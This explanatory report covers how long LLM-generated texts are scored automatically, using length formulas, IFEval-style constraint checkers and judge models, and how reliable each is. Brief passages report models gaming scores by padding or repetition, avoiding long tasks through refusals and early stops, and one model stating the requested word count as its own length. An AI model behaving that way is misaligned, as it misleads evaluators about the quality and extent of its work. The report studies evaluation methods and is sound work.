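# Automatic scoring of long generated texts: length checks, constraint verifiers and judge models, and how far each can be trusted

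## Long outputs and the three ways of scoring them

Automatic scoring of long generated texts is the use of software, instead of human readers, to grade the reports, stories and literature surveys written by large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems that produce text in response to a written request. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests with a fixed way of marking the answers. Marking a number or a multiple-choice letter is easy, but marking an answer of several pages is slow and expensive. In *LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 23 models each wrote 5,600 texts with target lengths of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That is too much to mark by hand, so most benchmarks of this sort rely on three kinds of scorer: formulas that compare a text's length with the requested length,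 programs that check stated requirements, and other language models that judge quality.

### What counts as long

A long output is a generated text of roughly 1,000 words or more, up to tens of thousands, though researchers define it differently. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research from Input to Output*, set the minimum at 4,000 tokens, or about 2,600 words. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, define long-form generation by type rather than length, as free-form writing in ordinary language, which excludes translation and computer code. Their definition is closer to the source of the difficulty, because free-form writing has no answer key. Length adds further demands, which Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, identify as overall organisation, consistency between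 sections, and coverage and depth across several subtopics. None of these can be assessed one sentence at a time.

The older automatic metrics need a reference text to compare the output with. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of measures that count the words, word sequences and word pairs a machine-written summary shares with ideal summaries written by people. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, instead computes the share of the generated text's short word sequences that also occur in a reference translation, and it lowers the score of a text that is shorter than its reference.

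A single sentence shows the weakness. Suppose the reference is "The council approved the budget on Monday". If a model writes "On Monday councillors passed the spending plan", the meaning is the same, but only three of the reference's seven words appear. If it writes "The council rejected the budget on Monday", six of the seven appear, but the meaning is the opposite.

Scoring by overlap with a reference causes limited problems in translation and short summaries, because good versions of the same sentence tend to resemble each other. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, attributed the failure of one ROUGE variant to the large and loosely constrained range of acceptable answers to an open question. Long articles can vary even more. *GEIS* (2026), which describes a system for generating articles, points out that an article often has no single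 reference answer and may be valid under several outlines. Two excellent reports on the same subject may therefore share little beyond names and common words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that BLEU scores for open-ended writing with a single reference are often close to zero even when the writing is very good.

### One request, three scorers

Suppose someone asks a model for a 2,000-word report on a town's new flood barrier. The report must have five headed sections, state that the barrier cost 41 million euros, and keep a neutral tone. The model returns 1,800 words under five headings. One section gives the cost as "€41m", and the last calls the barrier a triumph of common sense over bureaucracy.

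A length score is a number computed from the actual and requested lengths of a text. Formulas differ, but the one in *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) averages the lengths of several attempts and subtracts the relative deviation from a perfect score, so an average of 1,800 words against a target of 2,000 earns 90 points out of 100. The calculation takes little compute and anyone can repeat it. However, it uses only the word count, so a single sentence repeated until the text reached 1,800 words would also earn 90 points.

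The five sections, the cost figure and the neutral tone are all constraints, meaning stated requirements on the text. A constraint verifier, or checker, is a procedure that decides whether a text meets one constraint. It is deterministic if it consists of fixed code that always returns the same verdict on the same text. Code can easily count the headings, and here it finds five, but it would also find five if there were no text under them.

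The cost is harder to check. A program that searches for the string "41 million" will reject a report that gives the cost as "€41m", which is a false fail. It will also produce a false pass by accepting a report that says the barrier overran its budget of 41 million euros by half, although that is a different cost. Code can check very little about tone. A list of loaded words might catch "triumph", but it would not catch a report that quotes only the barrier's supporters.

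A judge model is a language model used to score, compare or check another model's text, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). The judge receives the original request, the text and some instructions, and generates a verdict, often with an explanation. In a whole-text judgment, it gives the entire report one score, such as 7 out of 10, or states an overall preference. It may instead mark a rubric criterion, a single written requirement such as "the report states that the barrier cost 41 million euros", as met or not met.

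A judge model can match "€41m" to the required fact and object to the closing line about bureaucracy, and it does both better than string-matching code. It is a poor tool for checking the word count, because a language model estimates length unless it has a counting program. A score of 7 may reflect the report's organisation or only its polish, and the judge's explanation isn't enough to tell which.

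A judge model can score one text at a time (pointwise), pick the better of two texts (pairwise), or rank several texts together (listwise).

Benchmarks usually combine scoring methods, and the methods can overlap. According to *LARFT* (2026), LongBench-Write requests texts of 500 to more than 10,000 words and combines a length score with a judge model's marks for relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience. In LongWeave, fixed code checks whether an entry is in the right place in a long list, while a judge model checks whether a biography includes every fact the task supplied. The biography check also verifies a constraint, but its result is not deterministic because it relies on a judge model.

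The overall score also depends on how a benchmark combines the scores for each part. Xiao and colleagues use the harmonic mean, a type of average that stays low if any part is low. A report that scores 90 for length and 20 for required facts would get 33 under the harmonic mean and 55 under an ordinary average.

### Three meanings of trust

Calling a score trustworthy can mean that it is repeatable, that it measures what it is said to measure, or that it still does so after developers start tuning models to raise it. A scorer can have one of these properties without the others.

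A scoring method is reliable if it gives the same text the same score each time under the same conditions. Length formulas and deterministic checkers are reliable by construction. A judge model may not be, because it generates a new verdict each time and its provider may replace it with a new version.

A score is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, take the distinction between validity and reliability from measurement theory in the social sciences and link each to a type of error. Random error reduces reliability by making repeated measurements disagree, while systematic error reduces validity by pushing measurements in one direction. Averaging ten verdicts from one judge therefore removes much of the random error but none of the systematic error.

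A scorer can therefore be perfectly reliable and still worthless. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, give the example of a thermometer stuck on one reading. They require a valid judge to keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone, and to change its verdict when an edit changes that quality. For the neutral-tone criterion, turning a paragraph of the flood report into bullet points should not affect the verdict, but adding the line about bureaucracy should. They also prove that meeting one requirement implies nothing about meeting the other. For example, a judge that marks every report as neutral passes the bullet-point test but fails the test with the added line.

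Validity also depends on what a score is used to claim. The 90 points for 1,800 words are a valid measure of how closely the model kept to the requested length, but not of how good the report is. Researchers usually check the validity of a judge model's scores by comparing them with an expert reference judgment, a human verdict used as the standard. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) accept this comparison as only one aspect of validity, because it shows whether the scores agree with a chosen reference but not what happens when people act on them. The reference may also be weak if the experts worked from vague definitions of quality.

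The last property, holding up under tuning, matters because developers use scores to train models as well as to rank them. A model trained with a judge model learns to produce whatever the judge marks highly. A score that is a fair guide to texts not optimised for it may therefore be a bad guide to texts from a model that has had thousands of chances to raise it. In an early example, Krishna and colleagues concluded that the ROUGE variant they examined was easy to game, since copying the question repeatedly could yield a respectable score. In the flood example, a model tuned on the length formula alone would be rewarded for padding its text to reach 2,000 words. The formula would still measure length correctly, but it would mislead anyone who had been using it as a rough sign of effort or substance.

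Published work doesn't always distinguish these words. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for example, uses "reliability" as an umbrella term that covers validity, resistance to bias, the independence of errors when several judges vote, and how easily an outsider can audit the procedure.

### Counting errors and agreement

Researchers test a checker or a judge on a yes-or-no requirement by collecting texts, getting an expert verdict on each, and counting how often the checker or judge agrees with the expert. The table below gives invented verdicts on 100 reports.

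| | Expert: requirement met | Expert: requirement broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer: pass | 88 | 8 (false passes) | 96 |
| Scorer: fail | 2 (false fails) | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Many papers call a false pass a false positive and a false fail a false negative. Papers that treat a violation as the positive result reverse these names, so it helps to check which convention a paper uses.

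Percent agreement is the share of texts on which scorer and expert give the same verdict. Here they agree on 88 passes and 2 failures out of 100 reports, or 90%. This percentage is high even though the scorer passed eight of the ten reports that broke the requirement. A program that passed every report without checking it would also reach 90%.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving both groups equal weight. The scorer correctly labelled 88 of the 90 true passes (97.8%) and 2 of the 10 true fails (20%). Its balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 58.9%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing or the 50% scored by the program that passes everything.

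Cohen's kappa is a measure of chance-corrected agreement, meaning agreement between two raters beyond what chance would give:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater accepts a report. The expert accepts 90% of the reports and the scorer 96%. If both gave verdicts at random at those rates, they would both accept 0.90 × 0.96 = 86.4% of the time and both reject 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.4% of the time, so they would agree 86.8% of the time. The observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868), or about 0.24. This is rather low, since 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement and kappa also differ in practice. Mei and colleagues report 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 for the yes-or-no questions that their own annotators answered about research papers.

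Kappa's weakness is that it depends on the mix of good and bad texts. Suppose a better scorer recognises 90% of true passes and 90% of true fails. Its kappa is 0.80 on a set of 50 good and 50 bad reports, but 0.59 on the 90-to-10 mix in the table, although the scorer is no worse. Its balanced accuracy is 90% in both cases. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend that measure for choosing judges, partly for this reason. They also argue that a correction for chance is irrelevant when the true answer is known. This is persuasive for the cost of the barrier, which has a right answer. It is less persuasive for neutral tone, where kappa is still useful because the expert is closer to being one more rater with an opinion.

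Scores and rankings need a different measure. Rank correlation compares the order in which two raters place the same texts, from 1 for identical order to −1 for exactly reversed order. Suppose an expert ranks five reports A, B, C, D, E and a judge ranks them B, A, C, D, E. Five reports form ten pairs, and the judge orders nine of them as the expert does. Kendall's tau, which subtracts the share of mismatched pairs from the share of matched ones, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Spearman's correlation, which is based on how many places each report has moved, is 0.9. Some studies report the share of matched pairs, here 90%, so the same disagreement can appear as 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the measure. All of these measures ignore the level of the scores. A judge that scores every report two points higher than the expert does still has a perfect rank correlation. That error doesn't affect the ranking, but it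 matters when the aim is to decide whether any of the reports is good enough to use.

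## What length formulas reward

A length formula determines how many points a text loses for missing its target length, and whether a text that is too short loses more than one that is too long. Benchmark designers use different formulas, so the same text can earn 67 points under one and none under another. They also disagree about what to count, which changes the measured length that goes into the formula.

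### Four formulas

In the formulas below, T is the target length and L is the actual length of the text.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter*, built LongBench-Write from 120 writing requests, half in Chinese and half in English, each with a stated length. Their length score is:

- if L is greater than T: 100 × max(0, 1 − (L/T − 1) / 3)
- if L is T or less: 100 × max(0, 1 − (T/L − 1) / 2)

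A text of the target length scores 100, and the score reaches zero when the text is four times the target length or a third of it. Bai and colleagues call the function piecewise linear, but below the target it is linear in the ratio of target length to actual length (T/L), not in the number of words, so each missing word lowers the score more than the one before. With a target of 4,000 words, the score falls by 17 points between 4,000 and 3,000 words, and by another 33 between 3,000 and 2,000.

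Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, start from the length deviation (LD), which expresses the miss as a share of the target:

LD = (L − T) / T

A text that is 10% too short has a deviation of −0.1. The length score then falls away exponentially on both sides:

- if LD is below 0: 100 × e^(5 × LD)
- if LD is 0 or more: 100 × e^(−2 × LD)

In the conference version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues say they set the constants 5 and 2 empirically. The score never reaches zero, and even an empty text would get 0.7 points. Anyone rebuilding the score will find an error in the appendix, which lists 22.3 points for a text 50% too long and 0.2 for one 200% too long. Those values match a constant of 3, whereas the stated constant of 2 gives 36.8 and 1.8.

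VOLTBench is the benchmark introduced in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, and the flood-barrier example above used its formula. It has a model answer each request five times. If μ is the mean length of the five texts and σ is their standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the mean), its two main measures are:

- mean length accuracy = 100 × max(0, 1 − |μ − T| / T)
- length variation coefficient = σ / μ

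The last option is a pass band. With a tolerance of 10%, a text passes if L is between 0.9T and 1.1T and fails otherwise.

The table applies all four to a target of 4,000 words. For VOLTBench it treats the length shown as the mean of the runs.

| Text length | LongBench-Write | LIFEBench | VOLTBench accuracy | ±10% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 words | 50 | 8 | 50 | fail |
| 3,600 words | 94 | 61 | 90 | pass |
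| 4,400 words | 97 | 82 | 90 | pass |
| 6,000 words | 83 | 37 | 50 | fail |
| 8,000 words | 67 | 14 | 0 | fail |

Scores in different columns are not comparable. A model that always writes 1.5 times the requested length would average 83 on LongBench-Write's formula and 37 on LIFEBench's. The 3,600-word text loses 6 points under the first and 39 under the second, although few people who asked for 4,000 words would mind. Zhang and colleagues chose a steep curve near the target to separate models that miss by a little, so a LIFEBench score of 61 can mean that a text was only 10% too short.

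The formulas can also rank texts differently. LongBench-Write and LIFEBench both place the 8,000-word text above the 2,000-word one, while VOLTBench places it below. The pass band can't rank the two, and it passes a text of 3,600 words but fails one of 3,599.

### Who minds a text that is too long

LongBench-Write and LIFEBench both take more points off for texts that are too short than for texts that are too long. Bai and colleagues argue that short outputs are often the bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues reason that a user can delete extra text but has to write whatever is missing.

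On LongBench-Write's formula, a 2,000-word answer to a 4,000-word request scores the same as a 10,000-word answer. On LIFEBench's, it scores the same as a 9,000-word answer. Favoring overlong answers over short ones this much might suit someone who wants raw material for a draft. It makes much less sense for a journal with a word limit, or for a manager who asked for four pages because they had no time to read more. Cutting an 8,000-word report in half also takes work, since the user has to decide what to remove and then repair what remains.

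VOLTBench's accuracy looks neutral, because 2,000 missing words cost exactly as much as 2,000 surplus ones. But a text can't be more than 100% too short, and it can easily be more than 100% too long. Every text of at least twice the target gets zero, while a 400-word reply to the 4,000-word request still gets 10. So for large misses the formula favours short texts, the reverse of the other two. (*LARFT* applies the same formula to single texts as a training reward.)

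This formula also doesn't match at least some of the requests. VOLTBench's sample story prompt sets a minimum number of words for each chapter. Suppose the minimum is 800 words for each of five chapters, and the benchmark uses 4,000 words as the target. A model that writes 1,000 words per chapter meets the minimum, but its accuracy is 75.

### Averages that hide the misses

Mean length accuracy scores the average length of several runs, so long and short runs can cancel out. Suppose a model answers the 4,000-word request twice, with 2,000 words and then with 6,000. The mean is 4,000 and the accuracy is a perfect 100, even though each run is off by 50%. Scoring each run separately and then averaging gives 67 with LongBench-Write's formula and 23 with LIFEBench's, and neither run falls within the pass band.

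The length variation coefficient catches this case. The standard deviation is 2,000 words, so the coefficient is 50%. But the coefficient has to be read together with accuracy, because a model can miss the target by the same amount every time. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* calls this "pseudo-stability" and gives the example of a model that was asked for about 16,000 words and consistently stopped at roughly 900.

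Signed deviations cancel in the same way, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues give for adding a bounded score. Their tables also report the mean absolute deviation, which ignores the direction of the miss. A bounded score hides how large the worst misses are, because once a text is several times too long, further excess barely changes the score. Suri-I-ORPO, a model trained for long outputs, missed "equal to" targets by an average of 506%, and Mistral-7B by 84%, but their length scores are almost the same at 27.4 and 26.7. When asked for 16 words, Suri-I-ORPO wrote about 360 on average. A user on a budget would therefore want to see the deviation as well.

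### "Equal to", "at most" and "at least"

LIFEBench tests requests for an exact length, a maximum and a minimum. Zhang and colleagues took 360 base tasks in English and Chinese: 120 open questions, 120 creative pieces, 80 reasoning problems and 40 summaries of long documents. They combined each task with the three types of length request and with ten targets that double from 16 to 8,192 words, for a total of 10,800 requests. A text under the maximum or over the minimum gets 100, and one that misses the limit loses points as above.

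The results, from May 2025, depend heavily on how the length instruction is worded. The average score across the 26 models was 48 for "equal to", 93 for "at most" and 82 for "at least". No model scored above 90 on exact targets, but 19 did on maximums and 6 on minimums.

Much of the success on maximums comes from writing very little, because an "at most" score measures only whether a text stays within the limit, not how much of it the model used. GPT-4o scored a perfect 100 when asked for at most 8,192 words and 1.6 when asked for exactly 8,192. In the exact condition it missed by 86% on average, which implies a typical length of around 1,150 words. A text that short satisfies the maximum, and so does a one-line refusal. Zhang and colleagues found that refusals, early stops and similar ways around the task made up more than 10% of responses on average once the target reached 8,192 words,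 so this is a practical problem for long targets.

Formulas for minimum lengths have the opposite gap, since they don't penalize surplus text. The model o3-mini scored 16.7 when asked for exactly 8,192 words and 76.2 when asked for at least 8,192. The averages don't show whether it wrote longer texts when given a minimum or only escaped the penalty for overlong ones.

LIFEBench's headline score also mostly reflects short texts, because six of its ten length targets are below 1,000 words. The table shows some scores for exact targets in the range this report counts as long output.

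| Model | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | Average of these four | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.8 | 73.9 | 66.9 | 16.7 | 58.8 | 75.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking mode | 58.1 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 36.1 | 48.6 | 61.3 |
| LongWriter-GLM4-9B | 30.3 | 30.6 | 45.5 | 33.7 | 35.0 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.7 | 25.5 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 26.9 | 51.9 |

GPT-4o mini beats LongWriter-GLM4-9B, a small model trained for long writing, by more than 14 points over all ten length targets, but loses to it by 8 points over the four long ones. For choosing a model to write reports, the scores at the relevant lengths are therefore a better guide than the overall average.

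These figures describe models from 2025 and earlier, and some of the weaknesses behind them may have shrunk since. In a case study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, Zhang and colleagues saw the model draft an answer, count its words and revise it, which helped somewhat with short targets but failed with long ones. Later models reason for longer and can often run a counting program. But the 2026 papers that apply length formulas tend to use older models. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* includes GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and *LARFT* trains small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

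*MA-Bench* (2026), a planning benchmark, tested newer models with and without its usual 3,000-word limit on answers. Without the limit, GPT-6 Astra wrote three times as much and its quality score rose from 0.485 to 0.562, while GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.370 to 0.493. The rank correlation between a model's average length and its quality score was 0.26 with the limit and 0.70 without it. These results show that a maximum length can lower a model's quality score, though they don't measure how accurately models hit a length target. An "at most" formula doesn't reflect this drop in quality, because it gives 100 to any text under the limit.

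### One name, three calculations

A length score is repeatable only if everyone calculates it the same way. *LARFT*, from March 2026, has the same first author as *LIFEBENCH* and uses its length score, but describes it as the percentage of responses within an acceptable deviation from the target. Zhang and colleagues defined the score in *LIFEBENCH* with no acceptable range, and it gives each text its own number of points.

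In the main results of *LARFT*, 26 of the 28 length scores equal 100 × e^(−2 × mean deviation), within rounding, which fits neither description. For example, a mean deviation of 10.80% gives a score of 80.57. This calculation averages the deviations before converting them to a score, and it applies the lenient constant for long texts to short ones too.

Length formulas can give different scores to the same pair of texts, such as one exactly on target and one half the requested length. Zhang and colleagues' definition gives them 100 and 8, for an average of 54. A 10% pass band gives 50, because one of the two texts passes. The calculation that fits the figures in *LARFT* starts from the mean deviation of 25% and gives 61.

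The effect also shows up when both papers test the same model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on exact targets, *LIFEBENCH* reports 37.3 and *LARFT* reports 53.8. *LARFT* leaves out targets above 4,000 words, but dropping the two longest targets from the *LIFEBENCH* results raises that average only to 44.4. Other settings also differ, including the randomness allowed in the model's output, so the formula may not explain the whole gap. Comparing scores within *LARFT* is safer than comparing them with the *LIFEBENCH* leaderboard, since all the *LARFT* scores seem to come from nearly the same calculation.

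### What goes into the count

Every formula takes L as given, but two programs can count different lengths for the same sentence. Splitting "The state-of-the-art barrier cost 3,600 euros" at spaces gives six words. Zhang and colleagues write that their count includes hyphenated words, but their search pattern splits text at hyphens and at the comma in a number, which gives ten. The pattern in *LARFT* keeps hyphenated words whole but still splits the number, which gives seven. It also matches a hyphen on its own, so it would count the dash at the start of a bullet point as a word.

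In ordinary prose such differences are small. If they added 2% to a text exactly on target, LIFEBench's formula would deduct 4 points. The differences matter more for technical reports full of figures and compounds, and for texts near the edge of a pass band. Both patterns count headings, numbered list markers, the words in a table and opening lines such as "Here is your report". A publisher who excludes references and captions from a word limit would get a different length.

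Asking a model how long its own text is doesn't help. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, the models tended to underestimate the length of texts that ran over a short target and overestimate the length of texts that fell short of a long one. GLM-4-9B-Chat gave the number in the instruction, however long its text was.

For Chinese, LongBench-Write and LIFEBench count each character as a word. Most Chinese words have two or more characters, so a 4,000-word target requires less content in Chinese than in English. Zhang and colleagues found that most models wrote too much when the instructions were in Chinese, and saw this as a possible language-specific bias. Counting characters as words may partly explain the excess, if models plan about the same amount of content in both languages.

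Tokens raise a different problem because each model family divides text into tokens differently. Bai and colleagues chose words for this reason. *Length Value Model* (2026) instead adapts LIFEBench to tokens, which determine how much computing a text requires, and counts them with each model's own tokenizer. A target of 4,000 tokens therefore represents different amounts of text for different models, and the paper warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research assistants, reports lengths in characters. In August 2026, average answer length ranged from 6,522 characters for Hy3 to 23,679 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The longer figure is roughly 4,000 words in English, but for Chinese text LIFEBench's rule would count almost as many words as characters.

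LongWeave mixes units. Xiao and colleagues set its targets in tokens, but write that they gave the models required word counts. They label the average output lengths as words in the main text and as tokens in the appendix, though the figures appear to be the same. Qwen3-14B averages 3,751 with the 8,000 target. If that figure is in tokens, the model produced 47% of the requested length. If it is in words, the model produced about 72%, assuming ordinary prose at 2,600 words to 4,000 tokens. That conversion is doubtful here because some tasks ask for program code or for dictionaries of 32-character strings, where a single "word" can take many tokens. Readers can still use the table to compare how much different models write on the same tasks, but not to judge how closely any of them followed the length instruction.

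### Cut-off texts and filler

Most model providers limit how many tokens a model can produce in one answer, and a text that hits the limit stops in mid-sentence. Several models in LIFEBench, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, had a maximum of 8,192 tokens, while the longest target was 8,192 words. In English, 8,192 tokens is about 5,300 to 6,100 words, so a model that produced all of them would score only 17 to 29 points for an exact target of 8,192 words, however well it could follow instructions.

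An output limit can also raise a score. Xiao and colleagues capped most models at 8,192 tokens, just above LongWeave's longest target of 8,000. If a model with that target gets stuck repeating a paragraph, the cap stops it only 2.4% over, and LIFEBench's formula would give the text 95 points. LongWeave partly avoids this problem because only two of its seven tasks include a length score directly. In the others, a text that breaks off early loses points for the missing content.

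Researchers can check for both faults. In a separate test of maximum output length, Bai and colleagues confirmed that no text had hit the limit and saw almost no repetition. Zhang and colleagues removed repetitive texts by hand when they asked models for up to 32,768 words. For the main LIFEBench results, however, they report excluding only empty outputs, about 0.1% of the total.

Milder repetition is harder to filter out. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o plan long texts and write them one section at a time, which raised its length score for requests of 4,000 words or more from 5.6 to 86.8. The texts sometimes restated earlier paragraphs or added needless summaries, and these extra words counted towards the requested length.

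## Audits of constraint checkers

A constraint checker returns only pass or fail, while a length formula deducts points for a miss. The checker's verdict is right only if its code tests the requested constraint on the right part of the text. Researchers have audited several checkers by comparing the code with the request, or the verdicts with human readings. The causes of the errors they found also apply to long outputs, but the error rates may not, because most of the audited texts were much shorter than 1,000 words.

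### How an IFEval-style check works

Many checkers follow the design of IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword or a ban on commas. Each test case pairs a prompt in ordinary language with a record of the instruction's type and arguments for the checker. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows the record for a prompt requesting a blog post about sleep of at least 400 words. Its arguments are "at least" and 400. The checker passes these and the generated text to the function for that type of instruction, which counts the words and returns true if there are 400 or more.

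The function does not take the prompt as input. If the minimum were 400 words in the prompt but 500 in the record, the program would fail a 450-word post with no sign of the error.

Prompts often have several constraints, and benchmarks report results in two ways. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the text meets every constraint, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints met. If the flood-barrier report meets two of its three constraints, it counts as a failure in prompt-level accuracy and as two passes out of three in instruction-level accuracy.

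Checkers of this kind usually have a strict and a loose mode. Strict mode tests the text exactly as the model wrote it. Loose mode also tests versions without the first or last line and a version without formatting marks, and accepts the constraint if any version passes, so an opening line such as "Here is your report" need not cause a failure. *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026) uses both modes in a benchmark of short texts in Brazilian Portuguese, with 59 types of constraint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.0% in strict mode and 93.0% in loose mode. Sabiazinho-4, a model specialised in Portuguese, scored 87.0% in both, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the mode.

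Loose mode can also produce false passes, because each constraint may pass on a different version of the text. One CAPITU prompt asked for exactly eight lines whose first letters spelled "CÉU" (sky). Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a heading and seven lines. The line count passed only because the heading counted as a line, but the acrostic failed because the heading began with a "#". A loose check can keep the heading for the line count and drop it for the acrostic, so the text can pass even though no single version meets both constraints.

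### Writing the answer key first

Word counts and commas are easy to check because the code needs no information about the subject, but facts are harder. One approach is to extract the claims from a finished text and look for evidence for each. In LongWeave, Xiao and colleagues instead decide first what a correct output must contain, then generate the source material and the constraint to fit.

In the biography task, a script generates a network of relationships around a central person and takes facts from it. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, as in the invented example "Ana Ruiz / worked for / the harbour authority". The script also turns each fact into a plain target sentence, such as "Ana Ruiz worked for the harbour authority". The model receives the three-part facts, with more facts for longer target lengths, and has to work all of them into a fluent biography of the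 requested length. Scoring compares the biography with each target sentence and calculates the share it covers.

The news task uses the Associated Press Stylebook, a guide for American journalists whose rules include spelling out most whole numbers below 10. GPT-4o wrote correct statements for a news topic, which serve as the targets, and flawed versions that break the guide's rules. For example, "The council hired nine engineers" might become "The council hired 9 engineers". The model under test receives the topic and the flawed statements, and must write an article that includes all of them in corrected form.

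Xiao and colleagues call these targets "verifiers", but a separate step compares the output with them. In three of the seven tasks, including the biographies, a judge model makes that comparison. The judge is usually Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and a different one could give different scores.

| LongWeave task | Target | What compares the output with it |
|---|---|---|
| Biography | A sentence for each fact | Judge model |
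| News article | Correct statements in the Associated Press style | Judge model |
| Sales report | Answers to set questions about a table | Judge model |
| Dictionary | A given entry at a given position | Code |
| State machine | The correct sequence of steps | Code |
| Paragraph reordering | The original order | Code (Kendall's tau) |
| Code fixing | A program that runs and follows the style rules | Code, though the paper also lists the style score among the judge's |

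Fixing the target first removes one source of error, since nobody has to guess afterwards which facts mattered, but others remain. In the news task, any mistake GPT-4o made about the style guide becomes part of the answer key. In the biography task, the paper mentions a penalty for invented information but lists only coverage as a measure. A biography that included every required fact and an invented prison sentence would still get full coverage.

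LongGenBench deals with a requirement specific to long texts, namely constraints that apply at set places. A request for a monthly diary of the flood barrier's construction might require a pump test in month 7 and a safety inspection every third month. Searching the entire diary for "pump test" isn't enough, because the test could be in the wrong month. The scorer must first find the entry for month 7 and then check what it contains. If the model has merged June and July under one heading, the verdict depends on how the scorer divides the text. Xiao and colleagues list LongGenBench as a benchmark with outputs of about 8,000 tokens and a judge model as its scorer. (They also list an unrelated benchmark of the same name, which joins short questions together and checks each answer separately.)

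### When the request and the check disagree

Dong and colleagues reviewed IFEval's test cases by hand, with help from user complaints, and sorted the faults into four classes: errors in the checking code, arguments that contradict the prompt, typos in the prompt, and constraints that no text can satisfy at the same time.

In the simplest case, a prompt clearly required the character "#" at least four times, but the function for counting characters accepted only the letters a to z. Dong and colleagues changed the code to accept any character. For most other faults, they changed the prompt. The revisions they list cover 49 of the 541 prompts (9%).

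| Fault | Prompts | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt asks for all capitals or all lower case, and the checker also requires English | 29 | False fail for an answer in another language |
| The prompt asks for two answers, and the checker also requires them to differ | 4 | False fail for two identical answers |
| The prompt asks for at least five sections, and the checker requires exactly five | 1 | False fail for six sections |
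| The prompt allows only one language but requires words from another, such as English keywords in Swahili | 3 | No text can meet the prompt as worded |
| The prompt says "at least 6 times" and the arguments say "less than 6" | 5 | Obeying the prompt fails and ignoring it can pass |
| The prompt asks for six asterisks and shows seven | 1 | The prompt contradicts itself |
| The prompt asks for an exact repetition of a request that contains commas, and bans commas | 6 | No text can meet both constraints |

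The 9% figure overstates the practical damage. Few models answer an English prompt in French, so the largest group probably changed hardly any verdicts, and a model asked for two jokes is unlikely to tell the same one twice. The 11 prompts with contradictory arguments or incompatible constraints are more serious, because a model that follows the instructions fails them. They make up only 2% of the benchmark, but the best models fail few prompts. Dong and colleagues measured 95.9% accuracy for GPT-5, or about 22 failed prompts, so 11 broken prompts are enough to hide most of the difference between two good models.

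Dong and colleagues repaired the contradictory cases in an odd way, by rewriting the prompts to match the checker's arguments. A prompt that had required the letter "o" at least six times now requires it fewer than six times. This made the test consistent but changed the task, so scores from the old and new versions aren't directly comparable.

Such faults are easy to miss because each part looks fine by itself. The main part of the same study needed thousands of new variants of the IFEval prompts, too many to check against the code by hand. Dong and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5-mini each prompt with its arguments and the source code of the checking function, and asked it to flag inconsistencies. It caught 898 of 900 planted faults. They had refined its instructions on those same 900 cases, so it may catch a smaller share of new faults. They also accepted many false alarms in exchange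 for the high detection rate, which is sensible when discarding a good prompt does little harm.

### What 100 audited verdicts can support

Bonás and colleagues audited verdicts instead of code. They sampled 100 automatic verdicts on texts by six models, across constraint types and difficulty levels. One person then decided whether each text met the constraint, without seeing the program's verdict.

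| | Human: constraint met | Human: constraint broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker: pass | 53 | 0 | 53 |
| Checker: fail | 8 | 39 | 47 |

All eight disagreements were false fails. Five came from the bullet-list checker, whose arguments included a minimum number of items that the prompt didn't mention. IFEval has the same kind of mismatch, and this benchmark was designed more than two years later. In two cases the checker mistook "nos" in phrases like "nos momentos" ("in the moments") for a first-person pronoun. In the last, the checker failed to recognise a valid connecting word.

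Bonás and colleagues report 92% agreement and a false negative rate of 8% on a sample in which almost half the verdicts were fails. Of the 47 fails, 8 (17%) were wrong. Fails are much rarer in the full results, where the 18 models' instruction-level accuracy averages about 91%. If 17% of those fails are also wrong, the true average would be about 1.5 points higher. This fits the paper's estimate that corrections would add 1 to 2 points to most models' prompt-level scores.

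The paper also concludes that a reported pass is reliable and that its scores are therefore lower bounds, but the sample is too small to support this. If 5.5% of all automatic passes were wrong, a random sample of 53 would still contain no errors one time in twenty. Even that rate would matter because passes are so common. Out of 100 verdicts in the full results, 91 are passes, and about 5 of those would be false. The other 9 are fails, of which about 7.5 are correct, so the checker would miss 5 of 12.5 real violations, or 40%. This is the pessimistic end of what the sample allows, and the best single estimate is still zero.

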